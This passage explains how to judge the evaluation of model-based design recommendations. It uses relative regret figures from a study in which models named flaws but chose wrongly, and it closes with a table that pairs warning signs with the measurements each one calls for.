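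SIRIS shows why counting errors is not enough, since a count treats all wrong answers as equal. For eight of the models, Hwang and colleagues measured relative regret, meaning how much slower the chosen design was than the best one. When a model named the flaw but still chose wrongly, the median regret was 14% if it had abandoned a good recommendation, 24% if it had kept a bad one, and 47% if it had replaced a bad recommendation with another bad design.

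Regret is the right measure for a decision, but it applies only to the options on offer, so a test with no regret in case 1 could fail as soon as someone adds a sixth option. It is also hard to measure precisely. With 246 real conversations for each of A and B, the difference between them is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the regret of 6 in case 2 could easily be noise. And a company can calculate regret only for options it has measured in real use, so if it never measured B in case 2, it would see no regret.

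Correlation and rank errors use all the options and better indicate whether the test could be used for other choices, such as screening out weak candidates. For a final choice, the company should report the estimated regret among the leading options, with its interval. If the decision depends on a fixed limit, the company also needs the size of the discrepancy.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Measurement it calls for |
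|---|---|
| The real measurements don't include the option that the model recommends | Real use of that option and the runner-up |
| A few dozen real trials show "no significant difference" from the forecast | Enough trials for the whole interval to fit within the tolerated error |
| The evaluator adjusted the forecast after seeing real results | A locked forecast, tested on new data |
| The test has never competed with a simple baseline | The errors of both on the same past releases |
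| Several simulators or judges always agree | A real outcome that none of them produces |
| The test found no faults, but nobody knows its detection rate | A blind test with planted faults and some fault-free systems |
| The correlation is high, but the best options have similar scores | The regret among those options |
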